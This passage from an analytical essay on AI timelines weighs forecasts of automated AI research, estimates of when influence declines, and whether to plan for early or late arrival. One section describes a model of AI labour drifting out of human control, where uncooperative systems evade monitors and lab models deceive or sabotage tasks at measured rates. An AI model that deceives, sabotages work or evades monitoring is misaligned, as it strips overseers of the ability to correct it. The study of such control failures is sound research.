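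METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A planner who waited for Anthropic to announce the milestone might therefore have learned of it months late.

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of the code, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, one of its leaders, Koray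 Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both findings could be right, because Anthropic may have better AI researchers or make better use of them. If so, Anthropic should be pulling away from Google DeepMind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that, at least among public models, DeepMind instead went from far behind to roughly level in six months. Anthropic may still have a large lead in models it hasn't released.

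Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no additional help.

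In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI was making them up to 12 times faster at their work. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. Comparing the two companies is risky, but people are probably better at saying what they would give up for a tool than at estimating how many times faster it makes them.

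The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker. The cause matters a great deal for forecasts because the boost from extra chips lasts only while the company can keep buying more, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could lead to faster and faster progress.

Lifland and colleagues assume that METR is right about the cause. They calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. This may mean that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to recheck the 1.7 figure. Among the model's runs that match that figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

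Tadepalli also objects that METR's findings on how quickly AI is taking over AI research don't show that, once AI does that research, it could build AI that beats experts at everything else. That might require data from fields where data is slow to collect. Someone who already expected a long gap between these two milestones has no reason to shorten their estimate because of METR's findings.

### How far the forecasts have moved

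Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A few years before 2026 | AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, median 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
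| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2028 while he was writing the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Alexander and colleagues, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A note later added to the scenario explains that they kept 2027 because it was still the most likely single year. Many readers took that year as a prediction anyway. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

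Moving the forecast later was reasonable at the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. But three months after the newspaper reported the later forecast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder more than a year earlier. Someone who had started a long degree because of the January forecast would then have had to reconsider.

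Most other forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 years away. Allowing for the five years that passed, the expected date moved about 40 years earlier. Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year in the first half of 2026, and he thinks that was typical of people who follow AI closely.

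A good forecaster will often revise a forecast, but shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A forecaster who expects to shorten their timelines next year should shorten them now. Kokotajlo's record passes this test better than Metaculus's, although someone who reasons well can also have a long run of surprises in one direction.

AI's ability on specific tasks has also surprised people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026 about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. At the time, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released the next month reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a confidence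 interval from 5 to 66 hours, but by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### How broad should the distribution be?

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution that takes both short and long timelines seriously, rather than adopting either. Well-informed people have disagreed about AI for years, and each of them knows things the others don't. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, you would have to think that people as well informed as you are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than you do, when a true peer would do so half the time.

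Ord adds that many of these people are unsure themselves. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving within about a year and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord divided this forecast into American presidential terms, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms. A government told only the median would prepare for the next term and ignore the 65% chance that this AI arrives earlier or later.

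Some of the disagreement seems to come from intuition rather than evidence. Lifland compared his forecasts for the AI Futures Project with Kokotajlo's and guessed that their biggest remaining difference over the automated coder was "a pure vibes-level difference". They share a model and talk all the time, so more discussion would probably not settle it.

The argument is weaker if some of the peers have been more accurate than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

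That is a good reason to give the Forecasting Research Institute's panel less weight than its members' general records suggest, but it doesn't show that the company leaders are right about the 2030s. Eighteen months of results mostly test how quickly AI improves at tasks that are easy to measure. Transformative AI also depends on progress in messy work, chips and possibly robots, and Lee's delivery robots show how slowly a working machine can spread.

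Taking other people's forecasts seriously would also change Ord's. His 80% interval starts three years after March 2026, so he gave transformative AI at most a 10% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for a similar level of ability. A planner who averaged Ord's figure with the middle of their range would get 25–30%. The planner would still see at least a 25% chance of transformative AI arriving after 2038, because Ord's distribution makes up half the average. The averaged forecast is still very broad, as Ord recommends, but it makes arrival before 2028 much more likely than his own does.

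Better evidence about AI could narrow the forecast of the milestone, but the date the window closes would remain uncertain because the gap between the two is uncertain. In the invented example, even someone who knew that the milestone would arrive in 2028 would not know whether the window would close in 2027, 2029 or 2033.

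## Can the decline of influence be estimated directly?

A planner who can't estimate the gap between an AI milestone and the loss of influence can skip the milestone and estimate the loss directly. Researchers have tried to estimate when people will make the important decisions, how much the range of possible futures will narrow, and whether humans will stay able to correct their AI systems. A planner can also estimate the yearly chance of each way of losing influence, or start from how long a remedy takes. Most of these numbers are rough guesses, but events could prove some of them wrong within a few years.

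### When will people make the important decisions?

Trevor Levin works on US AI policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025). In *Timelines to what*, Levin proposes asking when the most important decisions about AI will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. The answer is a distribution of decision importance, meaning the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in each period. Levin reports a rough version that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation.

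| Period | Share of decision importance | Share still to come afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 85% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 60% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 40% |
| After 2036 | 40% | |

If the importance of decisions is spread evenly within each period, half of it will have passed by the end of 2034. Levin puts the midpoint of Greenblatt's forecast for fully automated AI research at March 2031, almost four years earlier.

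Levin's explanation is that important decisions fall on both sides of a milestone. People have probably made some already, and they will make others shortly before or after they build an AI that could wipe them out. If they survive, they will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, secure or expand civilisation, and some of those decisions may matter more than any before them. If the milestone came in 2031, there could therefore be important decisions in 2030, 2032 and 2040.

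Counted from the middle of 2026, the split works out at about 6% a year until the end of 2032 and 5% a year for the next four years. This nearly flat rate doesn't rule out a "crunch time", because the split presumably averages over many scenarios. The decisions may bunch around whichever year AI systems take over AI research, such as 2028 in one scenario and 2034 in another. An average of narrow peaks at different dates comes out flat even if every scenario has a crunch.

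The 15% could therefore mean that about 15% of the importance will fall before 2029 whatever happens, or that there is a 15% chance that all of it will. Someone who arrives in 2029 misses 15% on average either way, but in the second case they will probably miss nothing and might miss everything. A donor who wants to hedge would need to know which meaning is correct.

The numbers may also be out of date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and described such guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable". Since then, Lifland and colleagues have moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. If these milestones come earlier, the decisions should too, though nobody has said by how much.

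For now the distribution rests on one well-informed person's judgement. Building it properly would require listing the decisions and weighing them against each other, but importance has no agreed unit. This also makes it harder to score than a rain forecast, which anyone can check by whether it rained. In 2037 a panel of historians could judge whether the three periods up to then deserved weights in the ratio 15 to 25 to 20, but they would disagree, and they could not yet check the 40% assigned to later years.

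Decision importance also covers everyone's decisions together. A summit between presidents in 2033 might account for much of the importance in that period even if the student with the PhD could do nothing to affect it. To estimate one person's influence from decision importance, the planner has to identify which decisions that person could affect and then adjust for leverage, as Levin goes on to do.

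### How much will this century settle?

In work for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This measures how much of the outcome will be settled, regardless of who settles it, which is different from the decline of influence.

Variance measures how widely the possibilities are spread. It is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean, weighted by probability. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the mean is 50, both possibilities are 50 away from it, and the variance is 50², or 2,500. If the variance then falls by a third, about 1,667 remains.

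That fall could happen in very different ways. Events might move an ideal observer from 50% to either 79% or 21% by the end of the century, which would leave a variance of 0.79 × 0.21 × 10,000, or about 1,667. Alternatively, there might be a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, which would also remove a third of the variance on average. People in 2101 will certainly have something left to influence in the first case, but there is a one-in-three chance that they won't in the second.

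Either way, MacAskill's figure leaves most of the future open. The reduction is smaller when measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is in the same units as the value itself. In the example, the standard deviation falls by 18%, from 50 to about 41. MacAskill also expects most of the reduction in variance to come from things other than human extinction or AI disempowering people. Those two dangers would therefore account for less than a sixth of the original variance, and the rest of the reduction would come from events such as a global concentration of power or the first division of space.

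A planner needs to know when in the century the fall happens, because the same estimate for the century is compatible with both a relaxed schedule and an urgent one. If the variance shrinks by the same percentage every year until 2100, only about 10% of it will be gone by the end of 2045. But MacAskill expects lock-in to follow AGI, and cites Metaculus forecasts that give AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. If the variance shrank in step with those forecasts, about 29% of it would be gone by 2045.

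*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that less variation among possible futures might hardly change their expected value. Immortality, for example, would certainly shape the future, but immortal people might entrench their mistakes or might learn from them and become much wiser. This is a good reason not to treat falling variance as lost influence. A coin toss to decide who rules the world would remove a great deal of variance, but nobody would have had any influence over the result. People lose influence only when an outcome they could have changed for the better is settled.

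Nobody can score the estimate, because there will be only one future and people will not see its final value. Forecasters could score parts of it, such as whether one country becomes dominant by 2050, but their judgment of how much each event matters would still depend on their ethics. Someone who thinks all reasonably free societies are about equally good will attribute most of the variance in the future's value to whether extinction or tyranny happens, while MacAskill thinks that futures directed by different humans probably differ dramatically in value. He presents the one-third figure as his own view.

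### Adding up the yearly risks

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. To use hazard rates, a planner lists the things that could close the window and estimates a yearly chance for each. As an invented example, suppose that competition between AI developers has a 3% chance of closing it each year, dependence on AI has a 4% chance, and a small group entrenching its power has a 5% chance. If the causes are independent, the chance that the window survives a year is

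0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.885

and the chance that it survives five years is 0.885⁵, or about 54%. No single risk looks alarming, yet together they are more likely than not to close the window within six years.

The causes probably aren't independent, since faster AI progress would make all three more likely. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, with yearly risks of 5%, 7% and 9%, or slow, with yearly risks of 1% each. The average risks are still 3%, 4% and 5%. The table also includes the two extremes, in which the causes coincide as often as possible or never occur in the same year, and a case in which the risks grow over time.

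| How the causes behave | Open after 5 years | Open after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54% | 29% |
| Never strike in the same year | 53% | 28% |
| Strike in the same years as often as possible | 77% | 60% |
| Even chance of a fast or a slow world | 60% | 43% |
| Independent, but every risk grows by a fifth each year | 40% | 3% |

The window is more likely to stay open when the causes that could close it are correlated. It can close only once, so if two causes occur together, one of them has no additional effect. In the case of the fast and slow worlds, most of the danger is in the fast world, and the slow world raises the average chance that the window stays open.

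In that case, the passing years also provide evidence about whether the world is slow. If the window is still open after five years, the chance that the world is slow has risen from 50% to 72%, and the risk for the following year has fallen from about 11% to under 8%. A planner who assumed independence would keep using 11.5% and become too pessimistic. The student could therefore choose plans that are easy to revise in 2031.

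Whether the risks grow matters more than whether they are correlated. A constant hazard rate suits radioactive atoms because they do not change before they decay, but AI systems do change over time. If the rate grows by a fifth each year, the ten-year figure falls from 29% to 3%. Anyone who quotes a constant rate for AI over more than a few years should explain why it would stay constant.

Insurers estimate hazards from thousands of deaths or fires. The window for AI has never closed, so the rates have to come from judgement or loose analogies. An annual risk of 3% has a 74% chance of causing no closure in ten years, and one of 5% has a 60% chance, so ten years without a closure would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. Forecasters could do better by predicting visible steps along each path, such as a government postponing an election or a large company becoming unable to operate without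 its AI. Those steps happen more often, and people can check whether they have happened.

### Modelling the contest for control

David Johnston has built a mathematical model of AI governability for the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. It tracks whether the labour that builds the next generation of AI stays cooperative with human oversight. AI developers increasingly rely on AI to find faults in AI. If the systems doing that work stop cooperating, people lose the tools they would need to correct them.

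The model divides AI labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool, measured by the task, so one system can contribute to both. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, because new systems inherit much from the old ones. Humans and cooperative AI also produce some uncooperative labour by accident, which the model calls leakage. Monitoring exposes part of the misbehaviour, and developers fix part of what they see. Uncooperative systems work on evading the monitors, and AI also gets harder to monitor simply because there is more of it. At each step:

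uncooperative share of new labour = (1 − share caught and fixed) × (leakage + uncooperative labour) ÷ all new labour

In EleutherAI's central estimate, AI speeds up its own development by 20%, so there are 5 units of human labour for each unit of AI labour. The AI unit is 0.95 cooperative and 0.05 uncooperative. Leakage is about 6.2% of human and cooperative AI labour, or 0.37 units. Adding the existing 0.05 gives 0.42 units, of which developers catch and fix 28%, leaving 0.30. Total new labour is about 5.9 units after subtracting the work discarded in fixes. The uncooperative share of new labour is therefore about 5%, the same as the current share, so the share seems stable.

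If human labour is removed, leakage falls to 0.06 units, the uncooperative pool adds 0.05, and fixes reduce the total to 0.08. But new labour then totals only 0.98 units, so 8% of it is uncooperative. The pool starts to grow, although no system has become worse, because human labour had been diluting the misbehaviour that AI systems pass on to their successors. As the pool grows, its systems also get better at evasion, and in the central run the pool settles at about 25% of AI labour.

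EleutherAI calls an uncooperative share above 10% high risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Johnston also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. In the central run, halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each bring the share below 10%. Changing only the human side, such as by making human developers more careful, would not, because the long-run result depends on what AI labour does once humans are a small part of the total.

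Some of the inputs come from measurements. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of its models' ordinary use, depending on the model, and Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. Johnston took 2.5% as the observed rate and assumed that monitors catch half of what happens, which gives the 5%. He based that guess on experiments in which monitors caught 30% to 90% of hidden tasks. He set the leakage rate so that the model would reproduce today's misbehaviour, and assumed that uncooperative labour reproduces itself as well as cooperative labour does.

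That last assumption is doubtful. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* acknowledges that uncooperative models today aren't viable without human help, and says that how this will change is the most important thing to understand. The model treats all misbehaviour as if it could propagate itself. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative pool ends up at around 1.5% and the danger mostly disappears. The model could also understate the danger. When Johnston let the leakage and reproduction rates fluctuate over time, the share of safe runs fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a brief period that favours uncooperative AI can do lasting damage, while a brief period that hinders it does little lasting good.

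The model measures time by growth in AI labour, so it gives no calendar date. Faster growth speeds up both pools equally, so the speed of takeoff cancels out, and estimating a date requires a doubling time. At EleutherAI's central guess of five months, AI labour matches human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later. The whole path to 10% takes 28 months at that rate, 17 months if AI labour doubles every three months, and almost 40 if it doubles every seven. The starting point may also have changed. If AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's work, AI labour there equals 70% of human labour, only about half a doubling short of matching it.

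Observed misbehaviour could serve as a warning. If it is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, a run of the model has a 60% chance of staying safe, compared with 29% if it is higher. The same test is more informative when AI labour reaches five times human labour, with chances of 79% and 22%. A sudden failure like the one in *AI 2027* would probably cause a temporary rise in observed misbehaviour, because new uncooperative systems need time to learn how to hide. A gradual failure might not show up at all. For every safe run in the sample, there was an unsafe run whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe run's indefinitely.

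This method is much easier to test than a distribution of decision importance. The model implies that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same old systems, and Johnston found this in Anthropic's published safety reports, although he already had the data. The model also implies that those audits should eventually stop finding anything new in an old system, and that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI replaces human developers, unless companies put more effort into safety. Checking these predictions would require companies to keep their old models, their tests and records of the models' work. A failed prediction would show which part of the model to change.

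The model's most important inputs still come from judgement. It also holds government policy and safety spending constant, but real governments and companies would change them if they saw misbehaviour rising. EleutherAI says the model should not be read as predicting one likely path. The model also describes what humans as a whole can still correct, so a planner would have to work out separately what a minister or a student could do at each stage.

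### Working backwards from how long things take

All of these methods try to say when the window will close. A planner can start from the other end, with the remedy, and ask how long it takes to work. The latest useful starting date is then

latest start = closing date − lead time

If the window closes at the end of 2031, a law that takes four years must begin by the end of 2027, and a research field that takes ten years should have begun by the end of 2021. Every remedy has its own deadline, as in Davis's point about the ball and the net.

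Past projects give some idea of the lead times. The last column below shows the chance that the window would still be open when a project of that length, starting today, took effect. It uses the invented hazard rates for independent causes.

| Project | Counted from | Took effect | Lead time | Window still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 on frontier AI | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | 88% |
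| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Talks on the protocol, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2.1 years | 77% |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years | 59% |
| Training AI from human preferences | Research paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.5 years | 51% |
| AI governance as a research field | Early efforts, about 2016 | Hundreds of researchers, 2026 | 10 years | 29% |

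The starting points are debatable. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and SB 53 built on the argument over it, so one year understates how long SB 53 took. The Montreal Protocol took two years from the opening of talks, but more than fourteen from the 1974 paper that warned about the ozone layer. A planner should count from where the world is now. An AI treaty would start from a later stage than ozone was at in 1974, because many people have already heard the warnings, but scientists don't agree about the danger of AI to the degree they agreed about ozone by 1986.

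The date for the field of AI governance comes from Ord's *Broad Timelines*, in which he recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years earlier. Governments now compete to hire people who work on it. Ord also gives an example of the whole method. Given his own broad timelines, he estimates a 1 in 5 chance that a new book would arrive too late, which leaves 80% of its expected value. Under the invented hazard rates, a five-year project would have a 46% chance of arriving too late, so people who agree about the lead time can still disagree about whether to start.

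Counting only completed projects also makes lead times look shorter than they are. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force, so it has no lead time to put in the table. A fair estimate would include such failures.

Estimating lead times requires less speculative data than any other method here. Researchers can collect the dates of hundreds of laws and treaties, forecast how long the next one will take, and score the forecast when that law or treaty passes or fails. For example, if talks on a binding version of Burnham's Manchester Compact begin in January 2027 and move at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, it will take effect in early 2029. The planner still has to judge which remedy would be enough and how much faster people would move in an emergency.

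Treaty negotiations can sometimes move very fast. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by October. But the last few weeks went quickly because governments had been discussing a test ban since the mid-1950s. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes a similar case from later in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear bombers, but each had to be able to check that the other had destroyed its aircraft. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like that only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time, so a government that waits for an emergency before it studies how to verify an AI treaty may need longer to find a method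 than to negotiate the treaty.

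## Which possible dates should get the most weight in planning?

Different dates call for different work. Somebody preparing for AI that arrives in 2028 might help a company test its next model, while somebody preparing for 2040 might train students. A planner whose forecast covers a wide range of dates can't do all the work that each one calls for. The most probable date isn't always the best one to prepare for, because the same effort may achieve far more in some scenarios than in others.

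Leverage is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome, given that AI arrives at a particular time. The weight a scenario deserves is

weight = probability × leverage

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2036. A researcher could lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 in a million if it arrives in 2028 and by 1 in a million if it arrives in 2036. On average, preparing for 2028 then lowers the risk by 0.6 in a million and preparing for 2036 lowers it by 0.4 in a million, so 2028 should get more weight even though it is less likely.

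In *Timelines to what*, Levin weights years by Greenblatt's rough split of decision importance instead of by probability. Levin then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
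| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The years before 2029 started with the smallest share and the years after 2036 with the largest, but the last column reverses this.

The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, where Levin works. Levin "crudely" reused the median answers to a slightly different question. Levin says the numbers may be totally wrong, but thinks the arguments for a steeper ratio are about as good as those for a flatter one. With multipliers of 2 for the early period and 1/2 for the late one, they would get 32% and 21% of the weight. With 5 and 1/5, they would get 59% and 6%. Although the percentages change a lot, the early period keeps the largest share as long as its multiplier is above about 1.7.

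The result is also sensitive to the forecast. If recent evidence raised the decision importance of the early period from 15% to 30%, and the other shares shrank in proportion, the early period's adjusted share would rise from 44% to 65%.

I think the multiplication also has a mismatch, because Greenblatt's shares concern when people make decisions, while most of the reasons for the multipliers concern when AI arrives. For example, a treaty signed in 2028 counts towards the first row even if AI arrives in 2040. It makes sense to give that treaty extra weight for neglect, since few people are working on such treaties yet. But part of the multiplier is there because an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that reason doesn't apply if AI arrives in 2040.

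### Why early dates might have more leverage

Greenblatt gave several of the reasons in a March 2026 reply to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*. He agreed that people should hold broad forecasts, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) lists similar reasons, along with opposing ones.

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had the chance to work on its risks, so each of them matters more. If every doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good, one more person adds half as much when 2,000 people are already working on the problem as when 1,000 are. By the late 2030s, governments and large companies may have joined the work, and today's projects will have had time to produce results.

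People disagree about how much specialists neglect the early scenarios. Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for them, but that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against an early arrival and may even be betting on it. One reader of the essay disagreed, saying that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how to solve them if AI comes soon, and that too few people are trying to delay AI. Levin isn't sure the field's current effort is far from the adjusted distribution. Nobody seems to have counted how many people work on early scenarios, though Delaney suggests that somebody should. A count would be useful because neglect becomes a weaker reason to prioritize these scenarios as more people work on them.

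An early arrival is also easier to plan for. If AI comes in 2028, people can already guess which companies will build it, roughly which techniques they will use and who will be president of the United States. A researcher who prepares for 2040 may spend years studying a kind of AI that nobody ends up building. Greenblatt adds that people think more practically about a situation close to the present one.

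Early arrival is probably also more dangerous. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk. The overall risk is 9% + 3.5% = 12.5%, and 72% of it comes from the early scenario. Delaney makes this point about people who think the overall risk is low. For them, the typical catastrophe might happen in a world where AI arrives around the date by which they gave it only a 20% chance of arriving. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should prepare for that early arrival.

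Finally, switching from early dates to late ones is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepares for 2028 and finds in 2029 that AI is still far off has time to make a new plan, but someone who prepares for 2040 may not have time if AI arrives much sooner. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful and do little harm if AI takes longer. The main exception is work such as building a movement, which takes many years and can't be rushed at the end. Another reader doubted the claim about harm, since AI companies can use the same assumption to justify racing to the front so that they can make the technology safe.

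Delaney finds the reasons for giving early dates more weight a bit stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is around early 2029 on the forecast Greenblatt gave in March and around 2033 on Ord's. Delaney acknowledges that this is very simplistic, and that in theory a planner should add up an action's effects across all the possible dates.

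### Why later dates might have more leverage

Mia Taylor and MacAskill question the usual preference for early dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026. One of their reasons is that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk, has been growing. They put its past growth at 10–25% a year, and at those rates it would have two to six times its present resources after eight years. The higher rate is for money and leaves out the loss of funds from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX accounted for $16.5 billion of the $46 billion that donors had committed by 2021, according to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, another version of the same note.

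Growth helps a given donor less than these figures suggest. If every doubling of total effort does the same amount of good, a donor's influence depends on their share of the total. If a donor's money and everyone else's effort both grow sixfold, the donor's influence stays the same. Growth favours later dates only for people whose resources grow faster than the field's. This may be true of many junior researchers, who will be far more senior in ten years, and of the whole community, if governments and companies don't catch up.

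Some work also has steps that must happen in order, however many people join in. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord grants that work for short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, but he doesn't think everyone should stick to projects with quick results. The chance that AI arrives first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it is still a much better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

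A delayed project has to do more good to justify the wait under Levin's adjusted figures than under Ord's discount. A project that first takes effect in 2033 misses the 68% of the weight that falls before then, so it has to do about three times as much good as one that takes effect immediately, assuming both keep working afterwards. A project that is ten times as good would easily meet that requirement, but most people probably don't have one available.

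The politics of AI regulation may become more favorable with time. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt AI safety regulations has a reason to prepare for later dates. The administration's September accord with AI companies is voluntary, so that view still seems mostly right about binding rules. Ord expects public feeling about AI to be much stronger by 2035, when unemployment might be above 10% and regulations that seem impossible now might pass easily.

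But Ord's picture of 2035 also includes reasons to expect less influence. Today's leading AI companies may have been replaced, perhaps because a bubble burst and ruined them. American export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. People who warned about AI may have lost credibility because many years passed without the transformation they described. A long timeline gives them more time to prepare, but the decisions may be in other people's hands by then.

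### The success curve

Another argument for giving later dates more weight is that success may be possible only if AI arrives late. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save them. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plays as though one of those cards will come. Jeffrey Ladish applied this idea to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). If disaster is nearly certain should AI come soon, a late arrival could be such an out, and planners should prepare for it even if it is unlikely.

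This seems to contradict the advice to go where the danger is greatest. Which advice is right depends on how likely success would be without help. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) explains why in a dialogue about a badly run drone company. One character wants to raise the chance that the drones will be secure from 0% to 10%. The other replies that effort is better thought of as multiplying the odds than as adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might make success five times as likely and improve the odds to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would then be 0.0005%, which makes no practical difference.

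A graph of the chance of success against effort is therefore a stretched S, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table shows the effect of work that doubles the odds of success.

| Chance of success without the work | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 15% | 26% | 11 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 85% | 92% | 7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

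A small improvement in the odds of success raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance without the work. This gain is largest when p is 50%. If the work improves the odds by the same factor whenever AI arrives, it has more leverage in the scenario where p is closer to 50%.

An optimist might give humanity a 70% chance of success if AI comes early and 97% if it comes late. Doubling the odds adds 12 percentage points in the early case and 1.5 in the late one, so the early case has about eight times the leverage. A pessimist might put the chances at 0.5% and 20%. Doubling the odds then adds half a point in the early case and 13 points in the late one, so the late case has about 27 times the leverage. Both think an early arrival is more dangerous, but they should prepare for different dates. Greenblatt acknowledged in the March reply that the argument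 from risk depends on how large one thinks the risk is.

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) argues that humanity is in a position where things could go many different ways and extra effort is most valuable. If that is true even when AI arrives early, the usual argument for giving early dates more weight holds.

Magic players know which cards are in their deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive AI, which makes it harder for a pessimist to plan for an out. Several of Ladish's readers thought this made the advice risky, because people will plan around the outs they have thought of and may spoil others. Ladish admitted to knowing of no real outs, and said that playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for some. A plan can also assume too much good luck. It may be reasonable to prepare for a late arrival that has a 30% chance. But if the plan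 also needs a friendly government and an easy solution to alignment, each with its own independent 30% chance, there is only a 2.7% chance that all three conditions will hold.

### What would success be worth?

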